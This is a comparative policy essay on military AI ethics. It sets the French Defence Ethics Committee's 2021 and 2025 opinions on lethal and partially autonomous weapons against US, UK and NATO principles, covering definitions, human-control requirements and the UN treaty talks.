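# The French Defence Ethics Committee compared with US, UK and NATO approaches to military AI ethics

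## The four bodies and the standing of their texts

Since 2019, several Western defence ministries and NATO have published ethical principles for how armed forces design, test and use artificial intelligence (AI). The hardest questions are about weapons, specifically how much of a lethal decision a commander may hand over to software and who is responsible if the software gets it wrong.

Four texts have shaped the discussion within NATO. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, proposed five principles for military AI. The Defence Ethics Committee, a French advisory body, recommended in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) that France refuse fully autonomous lethal weapons and accept partially autonomous ones under conditions. NATO's defence ministers agreed six principles for the responsible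 use of AI in October 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence published its policy, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", in June 2022. France, the UK and the US all belong to NATO, so each has to honour the alliance's principles as well as its own.

The French committee uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS, in French SALA) only for lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation, leave the limits first set for them and act without any assessment of the situation by command. It rejects these weapons but accepts partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS, in French SALIA), to which command may assign critical tasks, including firing, within limits of time, space and conditions. American officials use "autonomous weapon system" more broadly, for any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

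The texts also differ in official status. The French and American texts began as advice, the British one is a ministry's own policy, and NATO's is a political commitment between governments. This matters when comparing them, because advisers can make recommendations that ministers don't have to carry out.

### The law beneath all four

The four bodies' texts create no new law. They all rest on international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customs that limit what armies may do in an armed conflict. American lawyers call it the law of war. Its rule of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precaution requires forces to take feasible steps to spare civilians. These duties fall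 on states and on people, whatever weapon they use.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs this review itself and need not publish the result. France and the UK are parties to the protocol. The US is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* briefly describes how reviewers would check a weapon with added AI against existing legal requirements, for instance that it not be inherently indiscriminate or calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

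This kind of legal review works better for artillery shells than for software, which may change after approval if it receives new code or learns in use. The Defence Ethics Committee recognised this problem and asked for legality checks throughout a system's life cycle.

### The French committee

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, created the Defence Ethics Committee by an order of 17 July 2019, published the next day in the Bulletin officiel des armées as *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019). The ministry sometimes gives 2020 as the year of creation because the first members took their seats then. Parly attached the committee to the inspectors general of the armed forces and asked it to consider ethical questions in defence, including those that new technology raises. The committee may not consider the conduct of operations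 or pending litigation involving the ministry.

The minister appoints all 18 committee members for three years, renewable once. The president must not currently work for the ministry, and the vice-president is a general officer or an inspector general. The chief of the defence staff proposes four of the others, the head of the procurement agency two and the ministry's secretary general for administration two. The minister picks six more for their professional, scientific or academic expertise. The minister and the same three officials can put questions to the committee, and its president can also take one up without being asked. A seven-member technical section prepares the files. The committee meets in private, and its members may see the classified information that their work requires.

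The committee delivers its opinions to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. The order in the Bulletin officiel des armées does not oblige the minister to follow an opinion or reply to it. Bernard Pêcheur, the committee's president, told members of parliament on 17 December 2025 that it had delivered seven opinions, all of them public, and that the next would deal with high-intensity warfare. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025), he said the committee's work is to spell out the ethical problems that new technologies and new forms of conflict bring, offer the authorities options and inform citizens. Parly had not set it up to punish misconduct or fill gaps in the legal oversight of the forces. He said its ultimate aim is to help the forces keep their operational superiority without losing their values.

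The membership fits that purpose. The Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense*, as it stood in 2025, includes Pêcheur, a retired section president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the vice-president, General Bernard Thorette, a former chief of staff of the army. The other members include a fighter pilot who commands the national air operations centre, a military lawyer who has advised on operations abroad, a neurologist, a historian and a former head of the Crédit Mutuel banking group. Catherine Tessier, a research director at the aerospace laboratory ONERA, also serves on a national committee on digital ethics. An earlier ministry list also includes General Henri Bentégeat, a former chief of the defence staff. The committee therefore knows the armed forces very well, and it has no arms-control campaigner. Eleven of the 18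 people on the 2025 list, including Pêcheur, had sat since 2020 and reach the two-term limit in 2026.

Parly's request for an opinion on "autonomous lethal weapon systems" is dated 10 January 2020. The Defence Ethics Committee answered on 29 April 2021 with six guiding principles and 25 guidelines: one on method, two on research, eight on use, nine on design and five on training. The government had already renounced LAWS by then. The committee called that decision "unquestionably sound" and gave constitutional, legal and military reasons for it. Its well-known rejection of LAWS therefore endorsed existing policy, and analysts at the École de guerre économique, a French business school, likewise say the opinion consolidated France's position. Most of the committee's new work concerned the conditions for PALWS, where it wanted to give political and military leaders a framework for deciding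 which kinds of autonomy to develop. It also asked for the opinion to be revised regularly as technology and doctrine change.

The force of each guideline depends on the law or policy that supports it. France has ratified most of the treaties that apply in armed conflict, and its criminal code punishes war crimes, so a guideline that restates a treaty rule is as binding as the treaty. Other guidelines lack this support. For example, the committee wants France to keep sovereignty over the technology and software in the critical functions of a PALWS, the steps that lead to the use of force, but IHL does not require this. It becomes an obligation only if the ministry writes it into a contract, an instruction or doctrine.

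The ministry later asked for a second, wider opinion, on AI and defence. By then it was trying to speed up its use of AI, and had issued a new AI strategy in January 2024 and set up a dedicated agency, AMIAD, that May. The Defence Ethics Committee interviewed civilian and military figures and visited units that develop or use AI. Its *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces* followed in January 2025, with nine principles and 12 guidelines. The committee started from the view that France could not keep its forces out of AI research while allies and adversaries pressed ahead. It also returned to weapons review, and asked for methods of verifying legality that take account of the new risks. Like the first opinion, this one is advisory.

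### From American advice to department policy

The Defense Innovation Board worked more openly. The department's leaders asked it for principles covering both combat and non-combat uses of AI, and it spent 15 months on them, hearing from more than 100 experts. It collected public comments, including almost 200 pages in writing, and held two listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with specialists. The roundtable participants included winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms-control activists. Officials from close partner nations joined an informal working group that helped the board gather information. The board then tested its draft in a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses, and in a tabletop exercise with realistic scenarios.

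The five principles say that the department's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means that people stay responsible for the systems, developers guard against unintended bias, and experts can understand and audit how a system was developed. Engineers test each system for a defined use, and a person or an automatic mechanism can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The board also made twelve recommendations, mostly about building institutions and expertise. It wanted a senior steering committee, reliability benchmarks, better testing and an annual conference on AI safety. It also proposed sorting the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that mature technology in low-risk roles could move quickly while the rest got closer scrutiny.

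The Defense Innovation Board described itself as an independent federal advisory committee that "does not speak for DoD", and left the department to decide which principles to adopt. The board wrote that its principles were not designed to "restrict the Department's capabilities". That is accurate, because the five principles set standards for how to build and use AI and name no type of weapon that the US should give up.

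The board's first recommendation was that the department make the principles official. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, did so in February 2020, with some changes of wording. Under the French order, by contrast, the minister receives an opinion and decides whether to publish it, but there is no procedure for adopting it. Adoption made the principles department policy. Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems and was revised in January 2023, requires that AI in such weapons be consistent with them. The principles still rest on the secretary's authority, so a later secretary can revise or withdraw them.

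### The British policy and the NATO commitment

In the UK, the Ministry of Defence itself wrote "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" and published it with its Defence AI Strategy. The paper was policy from the day of publication, rather than advice that a minister could accept or ignore. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The policy directs the ministry's staff and sets the terms for its dealings with suppliers. It is not an act of Parliament, and the ministry can replace it. In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a more detailed internal directive that turns the principles into requirements for those who run AI projects, including the appointment of officers responsible for AI.

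The British also have an ethics panel, but it is not equivalent to the French committee. The panel brings in outside experts to advise the ministry on its approach to AI ethics, and it has no power to make decisions. The ministry states in the policy that the panel took no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject Parly put to the French committee. The British position on these weapons is therefore the ministry's alone, and the panel's existence is not evidence that its members endorsed it.

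NATO's AI strategy contains six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The allies kept them when they revised the strategy in July 2024. In the strategy, the allies commit to ensuring that the AI applications they develop and consider for deployment follow the principles. NATO takes decisions by consensus, so France, the UK and the US all agreed to this. The commitment is political. Members did not sign a treaty, no court can hear a complaint under the principles, and the review board that NATO later set up to help put them into practice cannot discipline a member state.

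Oddly, the French government has therefore committed to NATO's six general principles but not to the much more detailed guidelines of its own ethics committee. The two sets need not conflict. The Defence Ethics Committee asked France to monitor how other governments define autonomy and what positions they take, partly because French forces have to operate in coalitions.

### What each text covers

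The 2021 French opinion is the narrowest of the four texts because it covers only lethal weapon systems. The committee left out decision-support systems, even those that play a part in combat, and the digital devices that soldiers carry. It accepted that these might raise ethical questions of their own but saw no benefit in studying everything together. The opinion therefore excludes, for example, a program that sifts surveillance data and proposes targets for a human crew to strike with ordinary weapons. Such a program is not itself a weapon, but it may do a great deal to determine who dies.

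The Comité d'éthique de la défense closed the gap in stages. In an April 2022 opinion on the digital environment of combatants, it noted that digital tools raise new questions about how decisions are made and about human responsibility. Its 2025 opinion covered AI used "in or for military operations", including decision support, as well as military medicine, training data and the long-term effects of AI on organisations.

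The American, British and NATO principles have always covered military AI in general, from logistics and maintenance to weapons. They are broader than the 2021 opinion but do not cover everything in it. The Defense Innovation Board pointed out that AI and autonomy are different and that some autonomous systems use no AI. A weapon that selects its targets by simple fixed rules could therefore be a PALWS in the French sense but fall outside the board's principles, in which case only Directive 3000.09 would cover it. Conversely, AI software that schedules aircraft repairs falls under the American principles but outside the French opinion. The board also noted that the law of war does not apply to every situation in which the department might use AI, so its principles cover some peacetime uses that IHL does not.

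The 2021 opinion on weapons is most fairly compared with US Directive 3000.09 and the British Ministry of Defence's texts on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 opinion is the closest French counterpart to the general principles of the US, the UK and NATO.

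## Which weapons each text rules out

Of the four texts, only the French opinion rejects a named class of weapons outright. That class is very narrow, so the opinion is less strict than it looks. The British policy rejects weapons that lack a certain kind of human involvement, and the American and NATO principles do not exclude any type of weapon.

### The French definitions

The Defence Ethics Committee was unhappy with the word "autonomous". In philosophy, autonomy is the human ability to make one's own rules. The committee argued that machines lack this ability because people write their software, including any rule that lets the software disregard other rules. It instead used the meaning from robotics, where a machine is autonomous if it can operate independently of people and other devices, working out and performing non-trivial actions in a changing environment while still meeting its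 designers' requirements.

The committee defines a LAWS as a weapon with two properties. Its software can change the rules it runs on, particularly those for engaging targets, "beyond a determined framework of use", and it can compute decisions and act on them when no commander has assessed the situation. Under this definition, a weapon that finds and attacks targets unsupervised but can't change its own rules is not a LAWS.

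A PALWS is a weapon to which commanders can assign critical tasks within limits, after assessing the situation and while remaining responsible for what they assign. It must also have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep commanders from abandoning their duties to assess the situation and to report. It cannot compute a lethal decision that would change its own field of operation.

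SALIA stands for lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy". The French name has no equivalent of the English word "partially", which suggests a point on a scale. The French original, the Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021), says that SALA and SALIA differ in nature.

The opinion does not cover weapons that soldiers steer remotely. It also excludes automated weapons, which react in a fixed way or handle only "low-level" functions such as holding altitude. It covers cyber weapons if they can kill, for instance through an attack on a hospital or a power plant.

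A crude drone that classifies and attacks targets under fixed rules, with no safeguards, fits neither definition. It isn't a PALWS, which must have safeguards, or a LAWS, which can rewrite its own mission. The committee's conditions of use would clearly keep French forces from fielding such a drone, but its refusal of LAWS doesn't cover it. The drone is also probably easier to build than a LAWS.

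The committee quoted a broader definition of LAWS from *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (De Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), a report to the National Assembly. That definition covers weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention and in a changing environment, and many PALWS would meet it. But the committee stayed close to the position that French diplomats had taken in Geneva in August 2019, when they reserved the term LAWS for systems that can define or alter their own mission without human validation and use lethal force with no human control or oversight.

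### Why the committee refuses LAWS

The Defence Ethics Committee gave four grounds for ruling out lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The first concerns the chain of command. French military rules oblige soldiers to obey orders and make commanders fully responsible for the orders they give, but a weapon that changes its own mission is not carrying out anyone's order. This ground follows almost directly from the committee's definition of a LAWS as a weapon that acts without an assessment by command.

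The constitutional ground is more distinctively French. It is a principle that the committee's translators call "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces", drawn from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the constitution. Those articles make the president head of the armed forces, place the forces at the government's disposal and give the prime minister responsibility for national defence. If a weapon could extend its own mission or pick new kinds of target, some of that power would pass from elected leaders to software.

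The committee was more careful about IHL, writing that LAWS would give no assurance of compliance rather than that they could never comply. It gave the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers don't all respond in the same way, and the right decision depends on context, the rules of engagement and subtle signals from the surroundings, so programmers have no settled answer to encode. Better technology could weaken this ground but would do little to the other three. For example, a machine that could perfectly distinguish fighters from civilians would still be acting outside the chain of command.

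The committee's last objection to LAWS was based on military ethics. French soldiers commit themselves to honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force, and the committee thought LAWS would contradict all of these. It feared an identity crisis or a collapse of cohesion in the forces if machines took over the decision to open fire. It also warned that the French public might stop supporting operations that used LAWS.

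The refusal covers manufacture and export but not research, which the committee called "legitimate and vital". It thought France should keep studying autonomy to avoid falling behind, and so that French forces can defend themselves against an enemy's LAWS without using any of their own. It also wanted strict ethical and legal controls on this research, to prevent a gradual drift towards weapons that escape human control. It isn't obvious how engineers would test a defence against LAWS without building something close to one.

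### The American, British and NATO positions

The broader American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Innovation Board's paper cites. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, even if it can't rewrite its own rules. This includes supervised weapons, which an operator can watch and stop.

Many weapons that France classes as PALWS are therefore autonomous weapon systems under the American definition. Suppose French command orders a drone to identify, classify and engage armoured vehicles in a defined area for two hours. After launch, the drone finds and attacks vehicles with no further human decision. It would be partially autonomous under the French definition but autonomous under the American one. If the drone only identified vehicles and waited for an operator to choose one to attack, it would fall outside the American definition.

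The American term "semi-autonomous" adds to the confusion. It covers weapons that engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected, so a PALWS that selects its own targets isn't semi-autonomous. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) acknowledges that the two terms are defined differently, but says they address the same problem of describing what lies below full autonomy. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then a member of the committee and head of the French defence ministry's strategic research institute, wrote the article in his own name.

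The directive bans no class of weapon. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and it requires senior officials' approval for some systems. Jeangène Vilmer read the human judgment requirement as another way of saying that weapons should not be fully autonomous. That reading is generous, since the directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, and officials could in principle approve a weapon that the French would call a LAWS. The Defense Innovation Board's principles don't rule out such a weapon either, though one that rewrote its own mission would have great trouble meeting the board's requirements for traceability and reliability.

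The British Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Technical features alone can't determine which weapons this excludes, because the test depends on how people are involved in a weapon's use in a particular setting. A missile that is acceptable over an empty stretch of ocean might fail the test over a city. The British position is broader than the French refusal in one respect, because it could exclude a weapon with fixed rules if nobody had adequately limited or supervised its use. It is also harder for outsiders to check. Jeangène Vilmer quotes the British government's repeated assurance that it "is not developing lethal autonomous weapons systems", but it's hard to say what would breach that assurance without an agreed definition.

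NATO's principles do not rule out any class of weapon. The allies agreed on qualities that any AI application should have, such as lawfulness and reliability, and left each government to decide which weapons lack them. They would have found it hard to agree on a common list of forbidden weapons because the French and American definitions are so far apart.

### Four test cases

The Defence Ethics Committee doesn't consider a naval mine even a PALWS, although it kills without any human decision at the moment it explodes. The committee classed an underwater mine that detects a warship, with one main sensor and one main reaction, as a simple mechanism. Its classification thus depends more on how much the machine works out for itself than on whether a human is present when it fires. A mine that compared engine noises to tell a warship from a ferry would be classifying targets, so by the committee's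 reasoning it would be closer to a PALWS. The US directive excludes mines from its scope. However, Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report to the National Assembly, observes that traps and mines could count as autonomous in a minimal sense.

The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, is harder to categorise. Once the crew has switched it on, it detects, classifies and engages incoming threats without human intervention. Under the US directive, it is a supervised autonomous weapon system. The Defence Ethics Committee discusses it in a passage about accidents involving PALWS, which suggests that the committee counts it as one. But Jeangène Vilmer groups "some air defense systems" with mines as automated weapons, which respond in the same way each time their sensors detect an object. *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), a guide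 on the French government's public information site Vie publique, cites the 2020 parliamentary report for another reason why mines and missile interception are not fully autonomous, which is that humans supervise them. That reason fits a Phalanx with its crew nearby much better than a mine on the seabed.

None of the French sources treats the Phalanx as a LAWS, so the refusal of LAWS doesn't cover it. It is unclear whether the Phalanx is a PALWS or merely automated. If it is merely automated, the committee's conditions for PALWS don't apply to it either, even though it can shoot down the wrong aircraft.

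The French and American vocabularies differ most visibly on loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area, look for a target and destroy it by crashing into it. Jeangène Vilmer says that the Israeli Harop, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the American Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs could be categorised as PALWS. If command sets the area, the time and the type of target, and the munition then picks a particular radar or vehicle to hit, it's an autonomous weapon system under the US directive but not a LAWS. British officials would have to ask whether the area was small enough, and empty enough of civilians, for these limits to count as context-appropriate involvement. The French classification also depends on safeguards, so the same drone launched without them would not be a PALWS.

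The French definition is hardest to apply to a weapon that learns during its mission. The Defence Ethics Committee recognised that such a system could adapt to its surroundings but, without proper control over what it learns, could also behave in unwanted ways outside its intended framework. It did not forbid learning during a mission, and asked only that the ministry clearly specify the conditions under which a system may use continuous learning to compute new tasks. Jeangène Vilmer summarised this more strictly, saying that what a PALWS learns on a mission should not be used to program new tasks without human involvement.

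Whether a weapon that learns is a LAWS depends on what the learning can change. If it only helps the software recognise the same tank in snow, the employment framework stays intact. If it can add a new kind of target, the weapon has changed its rules of engagement. The first kind of change can gradually lead to the second. If the software comes to classify more and more objects as tanks, the weapon may begin to fire on tractors, even though command's written rule is still "engage tanks". The US directive avoids this classification problem because it defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets, whether or not it learns.

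### Is there anything left to ban?

Critics can object that France has renounced a kind of weapon no army would want, because commanders need to predict what their weapons will do and can't do so if a weapon sets its own mission. The weapons armies are actually buying fall under PALWS, which France accepts under conditions. If the critics are right, renouncing the first kind mainly makes France's acceptance of PALWS look principled.

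Jeangène Vilmer raised this objection himself and called it "a legitimate concern". He replied that the committee had not set out to legitimise any category of autonomous weapon. Engineers add autonomy by degrees, but people tend to assume that a weapon either is or isn't autonomous, and the committee wanted to move the discussion to the weapons in between. He argued that calling a weapon a PALWS does not make it acceptable, because it still has to satisfy several criteria.

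This answers the charge of bad faith well, but it doesn't really answer the charge that the ban is empty. Elsewhere in the same article, he says that no one wants a fully autonomous weapon and that its unpredictability would make it "militarily useless". If he is right, nearly all the practical effect of the French position comes from the conditions for PALWS, which are guidelines the minister need not adopt.

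The committee's opinion gives some reason to think that the ban covers weapons that could be built and that someone might want. The committee considered LAWS possible in the medium term and saw no reason to assume that terrorist groups, or states that don't share French values, would refrain from acquiring them. It also conceded in paragraph 55 that in exceptional cases "overriding the specifications could create an operational advantage" and that military command might find this acceptable, so even a French commander might sometimes want a weapon to go beyond its limits.

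That concession makes the line between LAWS and PALWS harder to maintain. A drone might be hunting missile launchers inside a set area when one drives across the boundary. If the drone reports this and a commander extends the area, a human has changed the framework and the drone remains a PALWS. If the software has standing permission to follow the launcher, the drone begins to look like a LAWS. The two drones could differ by only one setting. The Defence Ethics Committee recognised this problem and concluded that the line must rest on technical and organisational safeguards, such as certification and design features that prevent misuse, as well as on proper human use. An inspector would therefore have to examine the software's restrictions as well as the weapon's capabilities.

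Pribetich, a member of the National Assembly, doubts that this would work. In his report of June 2026, he calls the French criterion too formal and open to evasion. Once a legal or technical threshold exists, he argues, states have an incentive to build weapons just below it that they can quickly make more autonomous, which they would surely do in a war. He compares this, with reservations, to states staying just below a nuclear threshold. His report also overstates how strict the French position is. It describes the final decision to engage as a human prerogative in a PALWS, whereas the committee's definition lets command assign engagement to the system in advance.

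### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, when French diplomats launched talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, France (2024) proposed an additional two-tier protocol that would prohibit fully autonomous lethal weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. The submission describes a partially autonomous weapon as one to which command can assign the computation and execution of tasks. That description comes almost word for word from a non-binding opinion that the Defence Ethics Committee had given the minister within the previous three years.

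However, an annex to the submission, which France wrote with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway, applies "lethal autonomous weapons systems" to any system that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. This definition is very close to the American one and covers both tiers. Anyone who compares a French statement at the UN with the 2021 opinion has to check which definition the statement uses.

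The seven governments would prohibit systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, meaning those that can set their own objectives or change their programme or mission framework without human validation. This wording helps with the problem in paragraph 55, because a human-validated change would not put a weapon in the forbidden class. The annex would also prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control as IHL requires, or that cause superfluous injury. IHL already forbids these weapons, so the clause on human control adds more. A drone with fixed rules that couldn't tell civilians from fighters would be illegal under the annex, although the committee would not call it a LAWS. In the annex, safeguards are a duty for states and no longer part of the definition of the permitted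 class, which closes the gap in the 2021 definitions.

Pressure for a treaty grew inside France in 2026. In June the European affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted a resolution asking the government to promote the opening of negotiations at the convention's review conference that November. An opposition amendment in the Assemblée sought to mention a declaration from the Paris AI summit in which, according to the amendment's sponsors, France and about thirty other countries had promised never to use LAWS. On 10 November France's independent national human rights commission called on France to work for an additional protocol on autonomous weapons and recommended what it should contain (CNCDH, 2026). France had already endorsed such a protocol in 2024, so the commission was largely pressing the government to act on its own proposal.

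ICRC (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites the convention's protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a weapon early. States adopted that protocol before blinding lasers were in general use. The paper warns that the risks of autonomous weapons will be much harder to control once armies deploy the weapons on a large scale.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a weaker result than supporters of a treaty wanted. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Belgium but not France, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

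The convention works by consensus, so any government can block a text. This may favour the narrow French definition, because the major military powers would give up little by banning weapons that rewrite their own missions. A ban on everything that meets the American definition would cover weapons already on their ships.

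## What human control each text requires

A person can control a weapon in three main ways. An operator can approve each shot, as the crew of a remotely piloted drone does before firing a missile. A supervisor can watch a weapon that fires by itself and stop it if something goes wrong. Or a commander can set limits beforehand, such as an area, a time and a type of target, and leave the weapon to work within them. Crews often combine these methods. On a ship with a Phalanx, they set the limits, switch the gun on and supervise it.

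None of the four texts requires a person to approve each shot. All four allow control through limits set beforehand, but only the French committee specifies what those limits must contain.

| Text | Approval of each shot | Power to stop the weapon | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| French opinion of 2021 | Not required | Required in some form, with emergency deactivation "if necessary" | Required for every mission |
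| US principles and Directive 3000.09 | Not required | Required if an AI system behaves in unintended ways; an automatic cut-off may be enough | Accepted, but some weapons need senior approval |
| UK policy of 2022 | Not required | Depends on the case | Accepted if they suit the context |
| NATO principles of 2021 | Not required | Allies must be able to act, for instance by switching the system off | Not mentioned |

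### France: the employment framework

Under guideline 6 of the 2021 opinion, command must give a PALWS an employment framework for each mission. The framework sets the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must never operate without a framework, and it must not be able to go outside it unless the chain of command intervenes. For example, if a commander orders drones to destroy artillery in a valley between two and four o'clock, the drones may choose which gun to hit, but they may not leave the valley or continue after four.

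Three more guidelines deal with changes of plan. Only the chain of command may cancel a mission in progress or change its targets, and command must also evaluate the consequences of a PALWS's lethal actions (guideline 5). In an urgent situation, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework (guideline 7). One PALWS may give another a task, but command must approve the task beforehand if it departs from the original framework (guideline 8).

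The Defence Ethics Committee's discussion of learning during a mission is stricter than the guideline on it (guideline 9). The committee suggested keeping machine learning off-line so that people retain control over the data and over changes to the system. Yet it also accepted that a PALWS might carry software that can change its own rules, or those of another PALWS, during a mission. It said the chain of command still prevails, but didn't explain how a commander would overrule a change that nobody had noticed.

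In Guideline 17, the committee calls for mechanisms that keep the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". Its other safeguards include constant communication, position tracking, a command to abort and return to base, orders confirmed by two different means, and self-destruction if the link fails. The committee understood human control as supervising high-level goals rather than directly monitoring each combat action. Soldiers must still have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the system is trying to do and take over when necessary. That condition is demanding because, as the committee also warned, the results of machine learning can be hard to explain.

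The committee did not settle whether a machine may open fire without a human decision. It said it was "fair to wonder" whether targeting and firing are special functions, and left the answer to a risk analysis that takes ethical principles into account. Its questions for legal reviewers include whether a system should be able to fire without human intervention, and up to what stage command should be able to cancel the system's action.

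### Did the 2025 opinion loosen this?

The committee returned to human control in its second opinion on AI, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. By then it had seen armies in Ukraine and the Near East use AI in large-scale combat. In Guideline 6, the committee says the technology should, where appropriate, let command and its delegates adjust how far certain functions are automated. For example, a crew might approve each shot on a quiet patrol and leave more of the work to software during a mass attack. The committee says automation must be possible during saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more weapons than a human crew can handle.

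The second opinion also allows operators and commanders to rely on their own assessment, experience, intuition or discussions with their staff, and to reach a decision that differs from the system's result. Their superiors must treat doubts about that result as legitimate. A commander who has doubts should make the necessary checks "whenever possible".

The later opinion arguably loosens the 2021 position. The 2021 opinion set fixed rules for each mission, whereas the later one makes the acceptable level of automation depend on circumstances. It also warns against restricting a system so much that the forces lose its benefits. In a hard-fought war, nearly all the pressure would be towards more automation, and a commander's delegates might have very little time to think when facing it.

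The 2025 opinion differs less from the 2021 opinion than it appears to. The 2021 opinion already let command decide the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context. The 2025 opinion doesn't let a weapon leave its employment framework or choose a new kind of target, and it requires humans to evaluate the risks and decide whether to accept them. It also adds a duty to report lower-level decisions to a higher authority. The rules for PALWS are therefore the same, but the committee worries more openly about being too slow.

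The right to reject a result is also less useful for weapons than for decision support. An officer can refuse a list of proposed targets, but not a target that a PALWS has already computed and fired on. In that case, the officer's judgment must already have gone into the framework.

### The United States: judgment and senior approval

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09. The Defense Innovation Board used similar words for AI in general. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, recalls that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the standard was vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment, the time available, the weapon's function and the ways it might fail.

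In its "governable" principle, the Defense Innovation Board wanted engineers to provide for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The version that Esper adopted as defense secretary drops "human or automated" and "escalatory", and calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that demonstrate unintended behaviour.

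The first omission makes little practical difference. The board's "or" never required a human to switch the system off, and the adopted wording also allows either method. A larger gap in both versions is that they address only systems that misbehave. If a drone works exactly as its engineers intended but attacks a truck that refugees climbed into a minute earlier, it has not obviously malfunctioned.

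The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 goes further for weapons. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate them to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions. Its designers must also ensure that it completes engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions and, if it cannot, that it breaks off or prompts an operator for further input. The French committee's employment framework is similar, but it places these limits in each mission's orders rather than in the weapon's design.

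The directive also requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs of staff approve at both stages. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. The directive exempts several categories from this approval, including supervised weapons that target missiles and other objects to defend crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks.

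It is unclear how much of a barrier this review has been. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need".

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update of the directive. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to the defense secretary, fearing that a revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed in early September, so the January 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

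Meanwhile, Congress was considering whether to write the existing review into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. Under the draft, weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. This would be stricter than the French guideline on deactivation. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what the required human judgment would involve.

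The Pentagon's suppliers can impose their own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for contracts permitting "any lawful use" of AI models. The AI company Anthropic wanted to keep its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and a public dispute followed. Because the directive doesn't prohibit any type of weapon, a contract for any lawful use leaves the degree of human control almost entirely to the department.

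### The UK and NATO: "context-appropriate" and "appropriate"

The British Ministry of Defence requires context-appropriate human involvement, which can be either real-time supervision or control through operating parameters set beforehand. This is close to the French position, but the ministry has no equivalent of French guideline 6, which lists what command must decide for each mission.

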